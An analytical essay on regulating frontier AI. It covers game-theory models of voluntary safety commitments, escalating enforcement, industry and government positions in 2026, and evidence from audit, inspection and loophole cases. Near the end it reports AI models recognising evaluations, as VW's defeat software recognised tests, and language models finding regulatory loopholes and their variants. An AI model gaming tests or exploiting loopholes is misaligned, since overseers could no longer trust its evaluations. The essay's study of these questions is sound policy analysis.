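Some arrangements fall between an unenforced promise and a law that binds everyone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models one in which teams choose whether to commit to safety, and only those that break their commitment face a sanction.

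In their model, two teams race for a large prize. A safe team spends resources on precautions and advances at a speed of 1. An unsafe team skips the precautions and advances at a higher speed, *s*, but risks a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy the strategies that earn the most, to find which behaviour spreads.

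Suppose the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, and an unsafe team moves *s* times as fast as a safe one. The teams do better collectively by being safe when the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If *s* is 1.5, these thresholds are about 33 percent and 78 percent.

The table shows why, using a prize of 100. The model averages earnings over time, so finishing 1.5 times as fast multiplies average earnings by 1.5.

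| Risk of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Each of two unsafe teams | One unsafe team against a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 80% | 50 | 15 | 30 |

At a risk of 50 percent, the teams face the same problem as the two firms above. Both would be better off if both were safe, but each gains by being the only unsafe one. At 80 percent, the danger is enough to deter unsafe behaviour without regulation. At 20 percent, two unsafe teams earn more than two safe ones, so in the model a penalty on all unsafe behaviour makes the teams worse off. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by penalising unsafe behaviour only where the risk is high, but early in a technology's development nobody knows the risk well enough to do that.

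Voluntary commitments get around this lack of knowledge because each team chooses whether to commit. Before the race, each team can offer to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. A team that refuses can be unsafe without punishment, but a team that was willing to commit will then be unsafe too. At a risk of 50 percent, a team therefore earns 37.5 by refusing and 50 if both teams keep the agreement. A team that agrees and then cheats would earn 75, so the sanction has to take away more than 25 to deter cheating.

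In the model, the sanction slows the cheating team down. In one version, a third party such as the EU or the United Nations imposes it. In another, the betrayed rival imposes it and also slows down. In one case Han and colleagues studied, the cheating team drops from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 while the rival drops from 1 to 0.7, so the cheating team falls behind. They found that sanctionable commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in all three zones of risk. Where individual and collective interests conflict, commitments also produced more safety than punishment alone.

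These results support voluntary agreements only if somebody enforces them. A team in the model can choose not to join, but if it joins and then cheats, it is penalised. The Seoul commitments, which CSIS ranked among the lightest frameworks, have no such penalty, so the model gives little reason to expect much from them.

The model also leaves out the harm that worries regulators most, which is harm to people outside the race. A disaster in the model wipes out only the reckless team's gains. At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe teams together earn 120, against 100 for two safe ones. If a disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, that advantage would disappear, and a penalty on all unsafe behaviour might then be right. For the catastrophes that SB 53 covers, the losses to outsiders could be far larger than any company's profits.

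Several other assumptions matter for AI. Everyone in the model agrees on which actions are safe and can tell when a partner has cheated. Successful strategies in the model spread by imitation among 100 players, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they may not get a second chance after a disaster. The main analysis covers only short races between two players. So the case against blanket sanctions is fairly strong for modest risks that fall mostly on the developer, but weak for catastrophic ones.

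### Escalating enforcement

A regulator can also begin with cooperation and keep penalties in reserve. The best-known version of this approach is in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, whose theory of legal certainty came up earlier.

They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

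Ayres and Braithwaite's argument depends on companies having different motives. Some obey because they think they should, and a regulator that begins with punishment may make them resentful, so that they do only the minimum. Others obey only when it benefits them, and will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The regulator often can't tell which kind of company it is dealing with, but it can find out by starting gently, watching how the company behaves, and escalating if necessary. The most severe penalties rarely have to be used, but the company has to believe that the regulator would use them. Otherwise, persuasion protects no better than a voluntary pledge.

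Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, then enforced self-regulation, and then direct commands with penalties. If an industry regulates itself badly, the government has reason to move up a level. On this view, company promises and binding law work together, because companies keep their promises partly to avoid stricter regulation.

The EU's arrangement for frontier AI fits this pattern fairly well, with dialogue at the base and fines or the withdrawal of a model at the top. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice start with gentler treatment. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, the Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the code and has told them they can count on "increased trust". SB 53's pyramid is much shorter and stops at $1 million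 per violation. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would extend it with civil penalties that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

Escalation works best where a first offence does little damage. The two firms in the earlier example each gain 1 every time they are careless. Suppose the regulator detects half of all breaches, and responds to a firm's first detected breach with a warning and to later ones with a fine of 4. After the warning, the expected fine for each breach is 2, which is more than the firm gains, so carelessness is no longer profitable. But a calculating firm will have committed two breaches on average by the time it is warned. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but it is much harder to accept when a company runs a dangerous model without safeguards. In that case the regulator would need to intervene firmly at the first breach,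 or before it.

### The positions of companies and the White House

Amodei has moved from supporting transparency rules towards supporting binding controls. In June 2026 he argued that the government should require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His stated reason was that cars, aircraft and medicines can also cause mass harm and already have binding safety rules.

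In November, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and government power over the pace of frontier development. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. The waiting period is a specific rule, but deciding which training is risky would take a good deal of judgement. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that companies can build AI safely. Anthropic has taken some steps on its own, including delaying its next training run.

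In September, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said that companies needn't wait for legislation before they begin. These positions are compatible, because a company can take some precautions on its own now and ask for a law requiring the ones that would put it at too great a disadvantage if rivals didn't take them.

The Trump administration has preferred company promises to binding law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,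 summed up its terms for the companies as "police yourselves". At the event, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The administration's reasons are partly economic and partly about China. Trump said that strong regulation would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and officials want American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In the race example, the accord is a pledge, so carelessness is still a company's better choice unless it would lose customers, staff or official goodwill by breaking the pledge. The independent audits could help by making broken pledges easier to see.

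### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that leading companies want rules that they can afford to follow but their challengers can't. The administration had already called the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the November proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

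The worry about capture is reasonable in general. A $20 million testing requirement costs 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.1 percent for one that earns $20 billion. But a law can exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. The effect of Amodei's waiting period is also hard to predict. It would slow the leading developer, whose newest models are the most useful for building the next ones, but it could also preserve that developer's lead if everyone has to wait equally long. The charge of capture would be more convincing if critics identified which of the five elements burdens challengers more than leaders.

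Critics who want stronger regulation make a related complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection applies at least as strongly to voluntary protocols as to law, since companies write their own protocols with no legislature to overrule them. To counter capture, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and the standing to challenge its actions. An AI law could similarly give independent researchers access to safety records.

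### Regulating models or the companies that build them

The California bill SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. It would have required their developers to write safety protocols, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down.

In his veto message, Newsom argued that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. He wanted rules to be based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He still wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and called for clear and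 enforceable consequences for bad actors, rather than defending voluntary promises.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year later even though it also focuses on large models, so the objection about size can't have been decisive on its own. SB 53 requires less of developers, since it drops SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, proposed a different answer to the problem of size in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argued that frontier regulation should apply to large developers, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, instead of to individual models above a compute threshold. Training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers also improve models in other ways, such as letting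 them reason for longer before answering. Many risks also come from how a company operates, including its security and its internal use of unreleased models. A spending threshold would spare start-ups and university researchers.

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 strengthen this argument, because a law that applied only when a company released a model could have missed them. SB 53 already moves partly in this direction with its $500 million revenue threshold and its reports on internal use. However, a small company that copied or cheaply reproduced a dangerous model would fall outside a rule based on spending. Newsom worried about a similar gap, and regulators would need another rule to cover such companies.

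### International principles before a national law

Britain has put international agreement on AI ahead of a domestic law. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants such principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

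The race example gives one reason for this order. A country that fines only its own developers may leave them earning 1 while a foreign rival earns 4. But principles without penalties are a pledge between governments, and each government faces the same temptation to let its companies go faster. A national law can also reach foreign developers if it applies to everyone who sells in the country, as the EU's does. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would find it easier to leave.

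### The antitrust suit over an alleged slowdown agreement

Companies that want to escape the race without waiting for a law could agree with each other to slow down, but such an agreement may be illegal in the United States.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers across the country, and argue that an agreement to slow down reduces what subscribers get for their money. They also cite the July statement on competitive pressure as an early sign of coordination.

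The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves on restraint, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. To win, they will have to show an agreement, and several executives publicly endorsing the same essay may not amount to one. Even if the companies meant well, an agreement might still be illegal. The Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

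Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver looks unlikely for now. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Some lawyers think companies need an exemption less than they suppose. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already work together on safety through several legal avenues, which offer varying degrees of protection.

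No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, and the claims remain allegations. Even so, the suit makes the kind of voluntary arrangement that does best in theory legally riskier. In the version of Han and colleagues' model where rivals do the punishing, competitors agree on how to behave and slow down anyone who breaks the agreement, which is close to what the plaintiffs say is illegal. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour carries less risk, because it needn't restrict what anyone sells. A statute that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

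## Experiments on precision, discretion and inspection

Theories of regulation rest on assumptions about how people respond to vague wording, inspectors and auditors, and experiments can test some of these assumptions. If researchers randomly choose who gets a vague standard or an extra inspection, any later difference between the groups is probably due to that standard or inspection. There are too few frontier AI developers for such an experiment, so the best evidence comes from accountants, factories and ordinary workplaces.

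### Does vague wording restrain people or give them excuses?

Lease accounting makes a good test case because American and international standards long had nearly the same rule, stated with different precision. A company that leases a machine for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrowed money to buy it, so both sets of standards required the company to record such a lease as a debt. The American standard set the threshold at 75 percent of the machine's expected life, and the international one at "the major part" of it. A manager who wants the company to look healthier will usually prefer to treat the lease as an ordinary rental, which keeps the debt off the balance sheet.

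Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked finance officers to classify a lease under a more or a less precise standard. Those given the less precise standard were less likely to choose the treatment that made the company's accounts look better. This seems to be partly because a manager can defend a decision by showing that it meets a precise threshold. Under the less precise standard, the finance officers had more reason to worry that a regulator would second-guess them, and to consider the lease's actual effect on the company's finances.

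Kang and Lin (2011), in *Effects of the type of accounting standards*, found that 96 senior accounting students also reported more aggressively under precise rules when they had a motive to do so. *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, by Hunter, Rose and colleagues, describes a 2018 experiment by Peytcheva in which participants classified an ambiguous picture as a duck or a rabbit and were paid more for choosing the rabbit. Fewer people chose the rabbit under the vaguer guidelines than under the precise ones when the picture was less clear, but the precision of the guidelines made no difference when it was fairly clear.

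Hunter and colleagues then partly repeated the lease experiment, but also varied the executives' incentives. Their 135 participants in the United States and Bangladesh had an average of 18 years' experience, and more than half were chief financial officers. Each played the head accountant of a fictitious company whose earnings were just short of what analysts expected. Treating the lease as a rental would close the gap. Half read that executives could sell their shares at any time, and the other half that executives had to hold them for at least five years.

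The lease ran for seven years, with an option to renew for an eighth, which counted only if the renewal price was a bargain. Even those with the 75 percent rule therefore had to use some judgement. If the machine lasted ten years, for example, counting the eighth year would raise the lease from 70 to 80 percent of the machine's life.

Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely a rental) to 10 (definitely a debt). Under the vague standard, the average was 6.9 when executives could sell their shares immediately and 5.1 when they had to wait. Under the 75 percent rule, the average was 0.8 higher with the longer wait, a difference that could be due to chance. The vague wording was therefore associated with more cautious reporting when incentives were short-term and more aggressive reporting when they were long-term.

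Hunter and colleagues suggest that accountants with long-term incentives worry less about auditors and regulators, who mostly look for inflated current profits, and more about pleasing executives who would like to keep long-term debts off the balance sheet. Flexible wording makes it easier to leave those debts off. This explanation is plausible, but the follow-up questions support it only partly. Concern about the lease's real economic effect helped explain the answers under the vague standard, but concern about being second-guessed by regulators didn't help explain the answers in any condition.

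Participants with the vague standard took "the major part" of the machine's life to mean about 63 percent on average, so many of them were also applying a stricter test than the 75 percent rule. When Hunter and colleagues looked only at the 26 who put the figure between 70 and 80 percent, they found a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Some of the caution in lease experiments may therefore come from a lower threshold, which a legislator could also set in a precise rule.

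Vagueness can both restrain people and give them excuses in the same setting. *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives* describes a controlled experiment in which participants had a financial reason to report aggressively. Looser rules and unclear facts made it easier for participants to reason their way to the answer that paid, but at high levels of ambiguity they became more cautious.

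Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, found that precise rules and vaguer standards had similar effects on compliance when participants knew nothing about the social norms, but different effects once they had that information. Vague wording alone did not reliably make people more cautious in these experiments. A vague duty to test AI models "appropriately" may thus have a different effect in an industry where companies see their rivals testing thoroughly than in one where they see them cutting corners.

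### Random inspections and inspectors' own choices

Regulators also work under rules, some of which limit their freedom to choose where to inspect. If a rule requires inspectors to visit every factory equally often, they cannot spare their friends, but they must also visit factories they have no reason to suspect.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had too few staff to carry out the minimum number of inspections required by national and state rules. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, the researchers randomly split 960 high-polluting plants into a treatment group of 481 and a comparison group of 479. They paid for enough extra inspections to bring the treatment group up to the minimum. Each treated plant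 was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year on average. The regulator couldn't choose which treated plants got the extra visits.

The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator found fewer extreme violators through random visits than through visits it chose itself. When it used its own judgement, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times.

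Duflo and colleagues then built a model of the regulator's choices and estimated its main quantities from the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though they judged the regulator's information about pollution to be poor. Poor information can still help this much. Suppose ten of 100 plants do most of the polluting, and the regulator can make ten visits. Random visits will reach one of the ten worst plants on average, while a regulator whose hunches are wrong seven times out of ten will reach three.

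Lazear's model helps explain why the extra visits had so little effect, since a threat that is small everywhere deters only people with little to gain from breaking the law. But the threefold figure comes from a simulation that assumes the regulator is trying to reduce pollution as much as possible. A regulator that took bribes or wanted to protect local employers would use its freedom differently. A few random visits may be worth keeping, because the regulator can learn from them which of its hunches are wrong.

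The law set the same precise numerical limits on pollution for both groups of plants. The trial therefore supports giving inspectors discretion about where to look, which is compatible with setting precise requirements for companies.

### Auditors whom the factory chooses and pays

In many industries, companies choose and pay the private auditors who inspect them. Auditors may therefore lose a client by reporting problems and attract others by being known as lenient.

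Gujarat had required such audits since 1996 and had tried to prevent the obvious abuses. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm had to give up a plant after three years, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. Yet plants reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, so some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

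In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed these incentives for about half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

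To measure the auditors' honesty, the researchers compared their readings with repeat readings taken at the same plants soon afterwards. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust in the air. In the repeat readings, 59 percent did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit. The table shows the share of soot and dust readings that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

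| Audit system | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the reform. So the reform can't have worked merely by attracting more honest firms.

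About six months after the last audits, treated plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had records of violations and their other readings were also high.

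Although pollution fell, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and many were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator generally reserving its harshest penalties for plants that were far over the limit. Factories seem to have responded mainly to the level at which they expected serious punishment, rather than to the precise limit in the law.

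The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so nobody can say how much each part contributed. When the accuracy bonuses began in the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported at treated plants jumped, which suggests the bonuses mattered. But every treated plant got them at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depended on one another. Factories could have cancelled the effect of higher pay with side payments if nobody had checked the readings, and random assignment would have done little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of the work.

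### Inspections and workplace injuries

Pollution readings are one step away from actual harm. Studies of workplace inspections measure injuries directly.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency hadn't picked. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The improvement appeared to last at least five years.

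The study found no significant effect on jobs, wages, sales or survival, but it included too few firms to rule out moderate effects. The sales estimate was compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

Levine and colleagues used insurance claims to count injuries because inspections can change how companies keep their injury logs. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled in the late 1980s, after federal regulators fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. A researcher who relied on the logs could have concluded that enforcement was making work more dangerous.

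Levine compared the study to a clinical trial and called that design the "gold standard", but a US Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers had no list of the firms it chose from, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

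The same three researchers then studied a federal programme whose inspection lottery they could see in full. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them in manufacturing, transport or nursing care, with injury rates two to four times the national average. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7 percent of the time, so the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

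That estimate probably understates the effect of an actual visit, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited about a quarter of those not chosen within the following three years. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. Arnold Ventures' more conservative figure is 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each visit cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $1,400 or $4,250 per serious injury prevented, depending on the estimate. These amounts exclude what employers spent on safety.

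Johnson and colleagues also used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and found that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many. Simply choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. The Gujarat results also favoured targeting, but the regulator there relied on its own judgement, whereas a formula could direct the American inspections. Good information about where the danger lies seems to matter more than whether sites are chosen by judgement or by rule.

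In both American studies, the same binding law covered the inspected and uninspected workplaces. The results therefore show what inspections add to an existing law. They don't compare law with voluntary promises, but they suggest that a law without inspectors will protect less well than its text implies.

### Applying the results to AI developers

The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* points out that a workplace safety agency can inspect only a tiny proportion of its sites. An AI regulator could visit every frontier developer but would have difficulty deciding what to examine, because one company may run thousands of tests and keep far more records of its agents' activity than anybody can read. The case for targeting inspections also applies to choosing among these tests and records. Inspectors could spend most of their time on the systems that worry them,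 and some of it on records drawn at random to find out what they have been missing.

The audit experiment is probably the most useful of these studies for AI because the conflict of interest is so similar. SB 53 largely leaves arrangements with outside evaluators to the developer, and an evaluator who hopes to be rehired has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Gujarat's rules on auditor rotation and certification didn't prevent false reports, so similar rules for AI evaluators might not be enough. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their work.

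Some parts of the reform would be harder to copy for AI. Technicians who sample the same waste pipe with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two teams testing a model for dangerous capabilities may disagree because one is more skilled or had better access. A bonus for matching results could then penalise the better team. Repeat checks would work better for incident reports, which a second team can compare with the company's logs. Random assignment also needs enough independent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, while few organisations can test a frontier model well, and some of them may want other work from the developers.

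Honest audits also need a regulator that acts on them. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about 10 percent of the plants in the study, so factories had good reason to fear a truthful report. The EU's power to withdraw a model could have a similar effect if companies believe the Commission would use it. California's fines are capped, so a large developer has much less to fear from them.

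The accounting experiments are harder to apply to companies with large legal departments. Participants had to classify a lease whose terms were already fixed. A real company can have its lawyers redesign the lease, just as a developer can plan a training run to stay below a compute threshold. The experiments therefore probably understate how much a precise rule helps a company that wants to get around it. They may also overstate how much vague wording restrains companies, since the participants had no legal team to defend an aggressive classification.

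It would also be hard to use Levine and colleagues' method to show that AI inspections work. They could detect a 9 percent fall in injuries because injuries are common in dangerous industries. Catastrophic AI incidents are so rare that a regulator could halve the risk and see no difference in the count for many years. It could still measure whether company reports match the logs, or how quickly developers fix the faults that inspectors find.

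None of these experiments tested protection against a harm that nobody had foreseen. The Gujarat auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, so even an honest audit would have missed a dangerous chemical that wasn't on it. An AI evaluator who honestly runs a prescribed set of tests has the same limitation. Giving evaluators some time and access to look for problems the tests don't cover might help, but a second team would find it harder to verify their findings.

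## How precise and broad rules have fared in practice

The factories in the Gujarat audits faced a fixed list of pollutants, and few could have escaped it by inventing a new pollutant. Drug makers can avoid a list of substances by inventing one that isn't on it, and some have built a business on doing so.

### Drug lists and Britain's broad ban

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 bans substances by name or by chemical family. In the late 2000s, British shops and websites began selling "legal highs", which had similar effects to cocaine, ecstasy or cannabis but weren't covered by the Act. In April 2010, the government banned the best-known one, a stimulant called mephedrone, and many related compounds. Sellers moved on to naphyrone, which the new ban didn't cover, and the government banned that in July. The number of new substances reported to the EU's drugs agency rose from 24 in 2009 to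 101 in 2014, when it averaged about two a week.

Parliament then tried broad wording. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", except for exempted substances such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Producers can therefore no longer make a drug legal to sell by changing its molecule.

The Home Office's 2018 evaluation of the act found that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling these drugs. The share of people aged 16 to 24 in England and Wales who had used one in the past year fell from 2.6 percent in the year before the ban to 1.2 percent in the year after. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people. Deaths involving the drugs in England and Wales fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then rose to 125 in 2018, too late for the evaluation to include.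 The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of the fall in use may have happened without the ban.

The broad wording also caused some confusion. In 2017, two prosecutions for supplying nitrous oxide collapsed because the 2016 act exempts medicines and the gas is used as one. The Court of Appeal later ruled that the exemption didn't cover recreational sales. The government kept adding drugs to the old list, partly because the act doesn't punish ordinary possession. Britain therefore now has specific bans backed by a general one, much like the combination that did best in the earlier table of foreseen and unforeseen harms.

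The ban worked best against shops because they were easy to find and had something to lose. For the same reasons, an AI law that applies to developers is easier to enforce than one aimed at anonymous criminals, whether its wording is broad or specific.

### Diesel cars that passed the test

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds, so the software could identify it from clues such as an unmoving steering wheel. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. American regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

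Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

Volkswagen did more than exploit a gap, because American law already banned devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. In *Real-world exhaust emissions from modern diesel cars*, Franco and colleagues (2014) found that 15 new cars emitted on average about seven times the EU limit when driven on roads. Other manufacturers had more of a legal argument than Volkswagen. Many programmed their cars to reduce exhaust cleaning in cool weather, and defended this under an exception in EU law for protecting the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception couldn't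 cover software that was active for most of the year. The EU's problem was therefore partly that its test was predictable and partly that its exception was vague.

The EU responded with another precise rule. From September 2017, new models also had to pass a test on real roads, where they could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. That allowed 168 milligrams, still far below the 560 emitted by a car at seven times the limit. A looser limit can protect better than a strict one if it applies to something closer to the actual harm. Tests of AI models can also be a poor proxy for harm if a model can recognise them, even when its developer never intended it to.

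### Chips designed for the American export limits

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992. It also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed an export licence.

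Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it released the H800, a similar version of its next chip. Nvidia complied with the rule and told the public what it was doing. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model, one of the strongest open models at the end of 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

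The limit still had some effect, because DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slower connections. But the American government wanted to restrict China's ability to train advanced AI, and cutting connection speed by a third evidently wasn't enough to do that.

In October 2023 the government dropped the connection-speed criterion and controlled any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also added lower thresholds, including one at 2,400, and a measure of performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368. The H20 was much weaker for training, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20 too.

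Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had told chip makers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her warning in effect added a broad standard to a precise rule. Companies still knew from the rule what they could sell that day, but the warning gave them a reason not to invest much in staying just below the line. But the government took far longer than a day to act on the H20.

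Finding gaps like this takes skilled engineers and lawyers, but AI could make it cheaper. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu and colleagues gave language models goals to pursue in simulations based on past regulations. The models were not told to look for loopholes, but they rediscovered about 61 percent of the known ones. When the researchers closed a loophole, the models found variants that avoided the new wording. The simulations left out skeptical judges and damage to a company's reputation, which might make loopholes harder to exploit in practice. But the researchers also used a fairly small model, and a more capable one might find more loopholes.

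### SB 53's compute threshold and the Claude models below it

California's SB 53 uses the amount of computation that went into a model to gauge how dangerous it might be. When the law was new, an analysis by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), suggested that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

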